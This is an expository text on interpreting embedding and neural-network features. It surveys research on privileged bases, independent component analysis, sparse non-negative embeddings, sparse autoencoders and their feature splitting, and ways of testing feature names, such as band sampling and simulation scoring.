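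A neuron can matter to its own network without standing for an attribute that other networks also learn. When Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two separately trained networks as well as possible, the match was far from one-to-one, and widening the networks hardly improved it. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that separately trained copies of the image network ResNet20 matched better neuron by neuron than after a random rotation. The two findings are compatible because matching better than a random rotation is much easier than matching one-to-one.

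### Unusually large coordinates

Text embeddings usually come from a part of the network where this exception does not apply. The layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each read and write goes through a weight matrix that could absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) therefore expected large features to spread out over the coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates why a few coordinates in large models instead have values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had such outliers.

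They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest and equals 3 for a normal distribution:

kurtosis = E[(*x* − μ)⁴] / (E[(*x* − μ)²])²

Here *x* runs over the coordinates of one token's vector, and μ is their mean. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, and randomly rotating them lowered it to almost exactly 3.

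Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. Normalisation depends slightly on the coordinates, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't. Rounding errors were also unlikely to be the cause, because models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream performed as well as the original. That left the optimiser, Adam, which uses the history of each weight's gradient to set the size of that weight's updates.

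Adam's step depends on which axes describe the weights. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign that makes each step go downhill, gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1), whichever axes are used. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it is proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, 1.41), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), so Adam moves in a different direction even though the loss is the same. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed this effect in a transformer's attention layers. Two copies of a model that computed the same function, but with some internal weights rotated, remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at Adam's first step. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in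 *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that randomly rotating a transformer's parameter space can also hurt training.

Two groups then compared optimisers directly. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. Kurtosis exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 3 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimiser RMSProp, and about 3 with gradient descent. When they modified Adam to keep its gradient statistics in rotated coordinates, the outliers disappeared without loss of performance.

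A coordinate can take large values without corresponding to anything people can name. Kaul and colleagues saw the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the input text, so a large value there doesn't indicate whether a text is about tennis or tax. The researchers suggest that these coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and correspond to no meaningful feature of the text.

### Looking for a better rotation

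If the original axes are arbitrary, other axes of the same space might be easier to interpret. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for them without using labels or requiring non-negative values. It first centres the vectors and rescales them so that all directions have the same variance. It then looks for the rotation that makes the values along the axes as far from normally distributed as possible. A sum of independent quantities tends to look more normal than the quantities themselves, so the least normal axes are the most likely to represent single quantities rather than mixtures.

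The 45-degree example shows this too if A and B occur independently, each in a tenth of the inputs. Over all inputs, *a* and *b* then have a kurtosis of about 8.1, while *u* and *v* have about 5.6, which is closer to the normal distribution's value of 3. An algorithm that looks for the axes with the least normal distributions would recover *a* and *b* from *u* and *v*. However, the method returns at most as many components as the vector has coordinates, so it cannot give every attribute its own axis under superposition.

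In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied ICA to 512-dimensional word vectors trained with word2vec on mostly news and parliamentary text. They ran the five-word intruder test on both ends of every coordinate and component, drawing each intruder from the top 10% of another coordinate or component. This gave 1,024 questions per set. They also tested principal components, the axes along which the vectors vary most.

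The table gives the share of questions in which the judge found the intruder.

| Judge | word2vec coordinates | Principal components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

On questions about the original coordinates, people chose the correct word only modestly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. All three people agreed on the correct word in 90 of these questions, and on the same wrong word in 120. For independent components, the counts were 190 and 82. Models were scored as correct only if they chose the right word in at least three of five word orders, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those for people. But both people and models did clearly better on the independent components than on the original coordinates. Principal components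 did no better than the original coordinates, which suggests that a mathematical criterion for choosing axes helps only if it is related to unmixing.

A score of 42% sounds low partly because most components have only one meaningful end. In about seven out of ten components, the words for which that component was strongest lay mainly on one side. Musil and Mareček therefore put the highest realistic score near 50%, although someone who knew every meaningful end and guessed at the others would reach about 60%. If people either recognised an end or guessed evenly among the five words, they recognised about 27% of the ends for ICA and 14% for the original coordinates, or roughly half and a quarter of the components if each has one readable end. These estimates are rough because the shared wrong answers show that people don't guess evenly.

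The components that people can read are often very specific. In one, the top-ranked words are surnames of people called David, including Beckham, Letterman and Cronenberg. Years, percentages and basketball scores each have their own component. In vectors trained on fiction, one component corresponds to words for sounds and another to animals, and the words with the highest product of the two include "growl", "barking" and "purr". ICA starts from a random point, but many components from one run correlated strongly with exactly one component from another, so the starting point alone does not explain the readable axes.

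### Do single coordinates track grammar?

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, argue by contrast that specific original coordinates of standard text embeddings robustly encode properties such as negation. They had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. The sentences in each pair differ in one respect, such as tense ("The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly"). A tenth set paired unrelated sentences as a control.

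For each sentence and each of three older models, BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, they averaged the final-layer vectors over the tokens. They then scored each coordinate for each property. The score gives a weight of 0.6 to a statistical test for a consistent shift between the paired sentences, 0.2 to how much information the coordinate gives about which of the two sentences it came from, and 0.2 to the coordinate's weight in a classifier. They then trained classifiers on the highest-scoring coordinates, adding one at a time until accuracy reached 95% of what a classifier using all the coordinates achieved.

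A BERT embedding has 768 coordinates, and the classifier needed 4 of them for factuality ("is red" against "could be red"), 8 for polarity ("passed" against "failed"), and 11 each for negation and tense. It needed 30 for the passive voice and 392 for synonyms, where there is little to learn because the order of the sentences in a pair is arbitrary. The 100 lowest-scoring coordinates gave accuracies of 46% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

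These results are evidence that a few coordinates can be enough to recover a property, but not that a single coordinate represents it. BERT's coordinate 180 received the maximum score of 1.0 for definiteness ("the" against "a"), but the classifier still needed 25 coordinates. Coordinate 653 scored highest for voice and was also among the top ten for tense. The score ranks coordinates against each other without measuring how well or how specifically the best one represents the property.

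Picking out the most and least affected of 768 coordinates would produce part of the pattern that Karwa and Singh take as evidence, even if BERT's axes were arbitrary. Suppose that changing the tense of a sentence shifted its vector in a random direction. By chance, some coordinates would change more than others. The 11 most affected would account for about 11% of the shift's squared length, compared with 1.4% for an average set of 11. The 100 least affected would account for about 0.1%, so a classifier restricted to them would also do badly.

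Their control supports the same conclusion. A classifier using only the 25 coordinates that scored highest on the unrelated pairs, where there was no property to find, distinguished present from past tense with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 99.75% using all 768 coordinates. Tense information must therefore be spread widely enough for an almost irrelevant selection of coordinates to capture most of it.

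The results for the other two models look more favourable. In GPT-2, a single coordinate reached the 95% threshold for definiteness, factuality and voice. But 25 coordinates chosen for intensifiers such as "surprisingly" also separated active from passive sentences with 99% accuracy, so the information was hardly confined to a coordinate for voice. Sentence length may partly explain this, since "The game was won by the team" is two words longer than "The team won the game". Kaul and colleagues found GPT-2's most extreme outliers on the first token, and averaging over a longer sentence would dilute them.

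The best candidate for a coordinate with a name is in MPNet. One coordinate distinguished "the" from "a" with about 86% accuracy, while 25 coordinates chosen for any other property reached at most 67.5%. The experiment supports only the controlled-change claim. Supporting the name "definite article" would require ranking ordinary sentences by that coordinate and checking the highest and lowest, because differences in topic, length and style can also affect the value.

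Karwa and Singh's three evaluations do not compare the original vectors with randomly rotated ones, which would show how much the original axes contribute. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues made that comparison for 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026). For each target, they found the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of texts, then measured the correlation on another set. They repeated this after random rotations and after a rotation trained to maximize the match.

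When the targets were the coordinates of other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched brain activity in people reading the same sentences better than random axes did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. Random axes also scored lower on linguistic targets, including grammatical correctness and ratings of words for emotion. The trained rotation scored higher than the original axes in nearly every comparison.

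The coordinates of these models are therefore not completely arbitrary, and de Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical". But their advantage over randomly chosen axes is too small to justify naming a coordinate without testing it. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of a target's variance, while the best of many randomly chosen axes accounts for about 6%.

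## Features that are non-negative and mostly zero

A dense embedding's axes are close to arbitrary because rotating the vectors leaves the training loss unchanged. Requiring values to be non-negative can prevent such rotations. Several methods also push values towards zero, which produces count-like features. These are never negative, are zero on most inputs and grow with the amount of something present. The number of tennis players named in a headline is one example, though most count-like features don't take whole-number values.

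### Why they are easier to read

In the 45-degree example, the dot product of "A only" and "B only" is zero only because a negative term offsets a positive one. If feature values are non-negative, every term in a dot product is at least zero, so the total is zero only if every term is. Two inputs with a dot product of zero then share no active feature. As Wang and colleagues point out, training that pushes the dot products of unrelated inputs towards zero therefore also separates them on each feature.

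A value of zero can also mean that an attribute is absent, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off before calculating precision and recall.

If only a few features are active on each input, a person can read all of them. In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) illustrate this with the word "pear". They first made dense vectors with singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of principal component analysis. The nearest neighbours of "pear" were sensible words such as "mango" and "plum". But the coordinate on which "pear" scored highest had "action", "records" and "government" at one end and "sound", "need" and "species" at the other. In their sparse, non-negative vectors, about 51 of 1,000 features are active for the average word. The strongest feature for "pear" has "raspberry",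 "peach" and "mango" near the top. Weaker active features cover plural fruits, trees such as birch and fir, and foods such as brownies and pretzels.

### When the rule fixes the axes

The 45-degree rotation gave "B only" a value of −0.71 on *v*, which a non-negativity rule forbids. Rotating the vectors by any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees also gives "B only" a negative value, because it moves "A only" from (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ) and "B only" from (0, 1) to (−sin θ, cos θ). Rotating them the other way gives "A only" a negative value instead.

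This argument needs inputs that have one attribute without the other. Suppose the only inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which both have some of each attribute. A rotation of 20 degrees moves them to about (1.54, 1.62) and (0.26, 2.22). All the values are still positive and the dot product is still 4, so the original axes satisfy the rule and the loss no better than the rotated ones. The same holds for any rotation of up to about 27 degrees in either direction. Adding a single "B only" input would rule out the rotations in one direction, and adding a single "A only" input would rule out those in the other.

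Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for training on pairs of inputs. They assume that every input belongs to one or more hidden classes, that the two inputs in a related pair come independently from the same class, and that there are as many features as classes. If each class has at least one input that belongs to no other class, the best non-negative solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the features. Each feature is then proportional to the probability that the input belongs to one class.

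Attributes that people name often violate the last condition, because many of them are nested. Every headline about Wimbledon is also about tennis. With one coordinate for tennis and one for Wimbledon, Wimbledon headlines are at (1, 1) and other tennis headlines are at (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation moves them to (0, 1.41) and (0.71, 0.71), so all the coordinates are still non-negative. The first coordinate now responds to tennis headlines except those about Wimbledon. Sparse autoencoders often learn features with gaps of this kind.

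### Factorising a table of counts

The oldest of these methods is non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts with a table *V* of non-negative numbers, such as one with a row for each headline, a column for each word, and the number of times the word occurs in each cell. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to *V*:

minimise ‖*V* − *WH*‖², with *W* ≥ 0 and *H* ≥ 0.

Each row of *W* gives the features of one headline, and each row of *H* gives the words that one feature contributes. Features can only add words. If the tennis feature contributed "mortgage", no other feature could remove it, so every tennis headline would carry the error.

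Squared error is an odd measure for counts, because it treats a miss of 2 as equally bad whether the expected count is 1 or 100. Poisson factorisation models the counts themselves. It assumes that the count of word *j* in headline *i* is a random draw,

*y*<sub>ij</sub> ~ Poisson(Σ<sub>k</sub> θ<sub>ik</sub> β<sub>kj</sub>),

where θ<sub>ik</sub> is the value of feature *k* on the headline and β<sub>kj</sub> is how much of word *j* the feature contributes. For an expected count *r*, the loss is *r* − *y* log *r*, plus a term that doesn't depend on *r*. A count of 3 where the model expects 1 then costs 1.30 more than a perfect prediction, while a count of 102 where it expects 100 costs only 0.02 more. The hierarchical version of the method gives θ and β gamma distributions, which keep them non-negative and let most of them be close to zero.

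Chang, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warn in *Sparse encoding for more-interpretable feature-selecting representations in probabilistic matrix factorization* that naming a feature after the words with the largest β can mislead. The table β is a decoder, which turns features into predicted words. Naming a feature requires knowing what activates it, which depends on the encoder. The encoder turns words into features, and it may not be sparse even when the decoder is.

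A small example with three words shows why. Suppose a tennis feature contributes "serve" and "court" equally, and a law feature contributes "court" and "judge" equally. Fitting the features to the counts by least squares gives

tennis = (2 × serve + court − judge) / 3.

The word "judge" lowers the tennis feature's activation, even though that feature contributes nothing to "judge", because its presence makes it more likely that "court" came from the law feature. Poisson factorisation uses different arithmetic, but its features depend on one another in the same way. Chang and colleagues also show that the method can appear to find structure in random noise. They address this by making each feature an explicit weighted sum of a few input columns. A more general precaution is to name each feature by ranking inputs according to how strongly they activate it, instead of reading the decoder.

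In both kinds of factorisation, the data are counts but the features usually aren't. Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, built a network whose features are literal counts, as a closer model of neurons in the brain, which fire a whole number of times. For each feature, the network computes a rate and draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with that rate. The loss adds to the reconstruction error a penalty of

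*r*(1 − δ + δ log δ)

for each feature, where *r* is the feature's usual rate and δ is the factor by which the current input changes it. If the usual rate is 0.01, staying silent costs 0.01 and raising the rate to 1 costs about 3.6. A rarely used feature therefore stays off unless it improves the reconstruction considerably.

### Sparse word vectors

Word vectors provide the most direct comparison between dense and count-like features, because researchers can turn the first into the second and give both the intruder test. The method of Murphy and colleagues, called NNSE, does this by solving

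minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> (‖*X*<sub>i</sub> − *A*<sub>i</sub>*D*‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub>), with *A* ≥ 0 and no row of *D* longer than 1.

Here *X*<sub>i</sub> is the dense vector for word *i*, *A*<sub>i</sub> contains its new features, and each row of *D* is the direction that one feature adds. The λ term penalises large activations and makes most of them zero. The length of *D* is limited because otherwise shrinking *A* and enlarging *D* would reduce the penalty without changing the product. *D* may contain negative numbers, so two features can still offset each other in the reconstruction.

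SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, uses a small neural network that multiplies a word's dense vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This gives 1,000 features, from which a second weight matrix reconstructs the original vector. The loss has three parts: the reconstruction error, a penalty on any feature whose average activation exceeds 0.15, and a penalty of *z*(1 − *z*) on each activation *z*. Without the last penalty, a feature could have a value of 0.15 on every word, which would satisfy the limit on the average without ever being zero. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it produces more zeros but also pushes features towards yes-or-no values, which makes the degree claim harder to satisfy.

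The table gives the percentage of intruder questions that people answered correctly by majority vote. GloVe and word2vec are two widely used sets of dense word vectors.

| Sparse method | Starting vectors | Guessing | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE, 50 features | SVD | 17 | 28 | 86 |
| NNSE, 300 features | SVD | 17 | 46 | 92 |
| NNSE, 1,000 features | SVD | 17 | 44 | 72 |
| SPINE | GloVe | 20 | 23 | 68 |
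| SPINE | word2vec | 20 | 26 | 75 |
| Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors | GloVe | 20 | 23 | 28 |
| Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors | word2vec | 20 | 26 | 42 |

The gains from NNSE and SPINE are far too large to be noise. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the questions used only the top of each dense coordinate, so a coordinate that people could name only from its low end would have failed. But people also did poorly when Musil and Mareček tested both ends of dense coordinates.

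The last two rows show that sparse, non-negative features are not necessarily easy to read. Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors, an earlier method, produces such features, but they were little easier to read than GloVe's own coordinates. Tuning may explain part of the gap between this method and SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence, but ran the older method with its recommended settings, which its developers had tuned to predict how similar people judge words to be.

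Making features easier to interpret can also make them less useful for other tasks. NNSE did best on the intruder test with 300 features, but Murphy and colleagues found that it needed at least 1,000 to match SVD at predicting human judgments of word similarity. With 2,000 or more features, SPINE became easier to interpret but did much worse on practical tasks. In the extreme case where each word has its own feature, everyone could name the features, but they would contain no information about how words are related.

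Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, compared features with properties that people had listed for 541 nouns, such as "is a fruit" and "has seeds". They made sparse versions of eight sets of dense vectors derived from text, images or both. For each property, they found the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly in each dense set and in its sparse version. The sparse version had the stronger correlation 63.2% of the time. The dense sets had at least five times as many coordinates, which gave them more chances of a lucky match. When the researchers used SVD to reduce the dense sets to the same size as the sparse ones, the figure rose to 81.1%.

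Single features matched properties better in the sparse vectors than in the dense ones, but not because the sparse vectors contained more information. When Derby and colleagues predicted properties from all the coordinates at once, the average F1 score was 0.37 for dense GloVe vectors and 0.36 for the sparse version. With vectors from images alone, the sparse versions scored clearly lower, at 0.18 to 0.19 against 0.29 to 0.30 for the dense ones.

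Some of that gain comes from using Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and gives tied values the same rank. Suppose 16 of the 541 nouns have a property. A dense coordinate that ranks all 16 above the other 525 has a correlation of only about 0.29, because it also ranks those 525 in an order unrelated to the property. A sparse feature that is zero on all 525 can come close to 1. The result is therefore only partly evidence that sparse features rank nouns better, since it also reflects the usefulness of zeros.

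### Non-negative networks and sparse autoencoders

The same rule can apply during the training of a large network. Wang and colleagues took an image encoder trained on pairs and added a ReLU to its output, so that every negative value becomes zero. Their analysis uses the loss

−2 E[*f(x)*·*f(x⁺)*] + E[(*f(x)*·*f(x⁻)*)²],

where *x* and *x⁺* are altered copies of one image and *x⁻* comes from another. The first term pulls related images together, and the second pushes the dot products of unrelated images towards zero. With non-negative outputs, minimising this loss is mathematically equivalent to non-negative factorisation of a huge table of how often images form related pairs.

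With the non-negative features, about 90% of the values for each image were zero, compared with almost none in the original encoder. The images with the highest values on one of the original coordinates often mixed deer with aeroplanes, whereas those for a non-negative feature usually resembled each other. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 68.9% accuracy with the non-negative features and 66.8% with the original ones. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much information each feature carries that the others lack, and found that the benefit was uneven. The best non-negative feature scored 7.43, against 0.88 for the best original coordinate, but the averages over all features were almost equal (0.48 and 0.47). In one setting, 86 of 512 features were never active.

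This method requires training the network in a particular way. A sparse autoencoder works on a network that already exists and leaves it unchanged. Its encoder computes the features from a dense vector *x*, and its decoder reconstructs the vector from them:

*f(x)* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f(x)* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The function σ removes negative values. A common loss is

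‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>*(x)*,

which is almost the same as the one for NNSE. The main difference is that NNSE has to solve a new minimisation problem for each word, while the encoder computes the features of any new input in one step. Training consists of running the network on many inputs, collecting the vectors from one layer, and adjusting the two matrices and the constants to reduce the loss. In another common version, σ keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the λ term unnecessary.

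The dictionary size can be many times the number of coordinates in *x*, so the method may be able to separate attributes in superposition, which no rotation can do. Here too, the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction does not determine which inputs activate it.

### Splitting and absorption

Training an autoencoder to use few features makes it easier to interpret, but it also causes errors when attributes are nested. Suppose a network represents a text about a dog by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "pet" and one for "dog". An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both features, with a total activation of 2. If it replaces the "dog" feature with one that points along the sum of the two directions, that feature alone can reproduce the vector exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty on total activation, but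 the "pet" feature no longer activates on texts about dogs.

Peng and colleagues use pets as an example to explain what happens as the dictionary grows. If there is room for only one feature, it responds to all pets. With room for two, the best choice is one feature for dogs and one for cats, each including the "pet" direction, so no feature responds to pets in general. This is called feature splitting. With room for three, the autoencoder can have separate features for pets, dogs and cats. Absorption is a partial form of splitting, in which the general feature remains but doesn't respond to some of the cases it should, and more specific features respond to those instead.

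They found this pattern in sparse autoencoders for Google's text embedding model gemini-embedding-2. They compared dictionaries of different sizes, looking at the feature in each dictionary that best matched "begins with *a*". The table gives that feature's recall for four groups of inputs, sorted by their first two letters.

| Dictionary size | *ab* | *ah* | *ap* | *as* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
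| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The dictionary of 2,048 features had separate features for *ab*, *ap* and *as*, which responded to 78% to 89% of the inputs in their own groups. Someone who looked at the inputs that most strongly activate the general feature would see that they begin with *a* and name the feature for that. The feature could match this name with high precision and still miss most of the inputs in those three groups. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature seems to have the same problem, since it misses the prefix "al-" because another feature responds to it.

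Small dictionaries mix attributes that larger ones separate. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these.

### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

If larger dictionaries always split features into smaller ones, names would depend on an arbitrary choice of dictionary size. Peng and colleagues tested this with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, using 90 million texts and two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features for gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in all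 five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

Pairs of autoencoders of the same size, trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia data and one without it, shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't by itself explain the autoencoders' overlap.

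The threshold of 0.7 is lenient. Directions with that similarity are about 45 degrees apart, so even the mixed coordinate *u*, which has a cosine of 0.707 with both A and B, would count as a match for either one. A chance match is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but a matching feature can still have a large component in another direction. Persistence shows that a feature isn't an accident of one dictionary size, which makes it a better candidate for a name, but it still may not correspond to an attribute people can name.

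Splitting may depend more on the limit on active features than on dictionary size. The limit was as low as 32 features per input for the smaller dictionaries and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller ones, the general feature for *a* no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. A researcher who finds gaps in a general feature can try raising this limit before training a larger dictionary.

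These results support a theory in which every representation is a sum of "atomic" features, and larger dictionaries recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. The theory assumes that:

- each vector is exactly *Az(x)*, where *A* contains a fixed set of directions and *z(x)* contains non-negative activations, at most *K* of them above zero;
- the directions are distinct enough that no combination of up to 2*K* of them nearly cancels out;
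- each atomic feature is sometimes active without each of the others, and the active ones take a wide range of values in every combination;
- the autoencoder uses the right limit *K* and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss.

Under these assumptions, a dictionary of size *m* recovers every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below the *m*-th. This guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed features grows with √*m*. A dictionary of 4,096 is therefore guaranteed to recover 64 features, up to a constant, whereas about 2,900 persisted in the experiments. The paper's simulations suggest that the guarantee is too pessimistic, but the theory does not yet explain the size of the effect.

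Nested attributes break the third assumption, since "dog" is never active without "pet", so Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for them. Let *p* and *q* be the activations of "pet" and "dog". The vector stays the same if the "pet" activation becomes *p* − *q* and the "pet" direction is added to the "dog" direction. If *p* and *q* are always equal for dogs, the new "pet" activation is zero on every dog, so non-negativity doesn't rule out the change. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that some inputs have more "dog" than "pet", which would make *p* − *q* negative. Non-negativity again determines the features only if such inputs exist. Whether they exist for a given pair of attributes has to be tested, and the evidence so far comes from two embedding models, not from the inner layers of models that write text.

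### Features active on many inputs

Some features of sparse autoencoders are active often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in the small language model Gemma 2 2B. To test whether training the autoencoder had created these features, they removed the features' directions from the model's vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few features of this kind. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the frequent activity reflects something in the model.

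Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A single non-negative feature can't represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, so the autoencoder uses one feature for each side. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. Reading only one feature of the pair shows only one end of the scale. A researcher can subtract one activation from the other to recover the signed quantity, then rank inputs by it and read the inputs at both ends.

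Some frequently active features have simple names, though a list of top inputs would not always suggest them. Several track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. Others raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with *R*. Its name describes its effect on the output, so the name depends on the use claim.

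The hardest cases are features whose meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair of opposite features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues raised the activation of one feature in a pair while the model was writing, then asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the output resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that these features mark whichever topic is current, but they can't rule out an abstract attribute that nobody has named.

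## Testing a name over the whole range of activation

A list of top-ranked inputs can suggest a clear name that holds only for the collection the inputs came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from four collections by their values on single coordinates of BERT's final layer. On coordinate 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and recounted events such as an air battle in September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the plausible name it suggested.

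### Why the top of the ranking depends on the collection

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked lists for coordinates, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the lists drawn at random. So the sentences in most of the top-ranked lists did have something in common. But each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions also produced patterns just as often as coordinates did, so finding a pattern for a coordinate is not evidence that BERT's own axes are special.

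Ten sentences are about 0.006% of the 164,246 Quora questions, so they show only the far tail of the ranking, which differs between collections. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy, so the four collections occupy different regions of the embedding space. Sentences with similar vectors also tend to have similar content, so the sentences furthest along a direction may be a small cluster with its own theme, even if the direction tracks something else. For example, a coordinate that rose with the number of proper names could put questions about songs at the top of one collection and sentences about battles at the top of another.

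A few unusual sentences make the problem worse. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from all the others took up 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of the 768 lists. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of questions, so outliers explain only part of it.

To look for trends across the whole range, they also sorted each collection into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each band. Within a single collection, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest band to the highest in 23% to 30% of coordinate-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs rose in all four collections or fell in all four. If trends were unrelated across collections, the figure would be about 0.06%, so some directions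 do have a meaning that carries over. But most trends found in one collection do not carry over, and the tokens with the most consistent trends were mainly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was".

### Sampling from every band

A name for the whole feature needs evidence from the whole range of activation, preferably in more than one collection. For a count-like feature, the researcher sets the zeros aside and divides the non-zero activations into bands, such as quarters with equal numbers of inputs. For a signed feature, the bands run from the lowest value to the highest. A rater who can't see the activations then judges the same number of held-out inputs from each band.

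Suppose the rater reads 30 headlines from each quarter, and the name "tennis" fits 28, 20, 9 and 4 of them, from the strongest quarter to the weakest. Precision is 93% in the top quarter but only 51% overall. If the headlines that don't fit are about badminton and squash, "racket sports" may be a better name. If they have nothing in common, the researcher can keep "tennis" but should state the activation above which it holds.

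The choice of examples matters in the same way when a language model writes the name. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a model describe each SAE feature from 40 short texts that activated it. Descriptions based only on top-ranked texts were often concise and specific, but missed the weaker activations. Drawing the texts evenly from ten bands of activation strength sometimes gave descriptions too broad to be useful. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) combined the two approaches, using up to ten top-ranked texts and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations.

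### Predicting activations from a description

People can't check thousands of names band by band. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave both the naming and the checking to GPT-4, which they used to explain neurons in GPT-2. Their method, known as simulation scoring, has four steps:

1. Run the network on many texts and record the feature's activation on every token.
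2. Show one model, the explainer, some of these texts with their activations, and have it write a short description.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, only the description and a different set of texts. It predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true activations. This is the explanation score.

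If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the true activation on token *i* and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the prediction, with means *ā* and *p̄*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*)(*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*)² × Σ(*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p̄*)²).

The correlation between the simulator's predictions and the true activations equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and it is near 0 when the two have no linear relationship. The units don't matter, so the simulator can use a scale from 0 to 10 even if the true activations run from 0 to 300.

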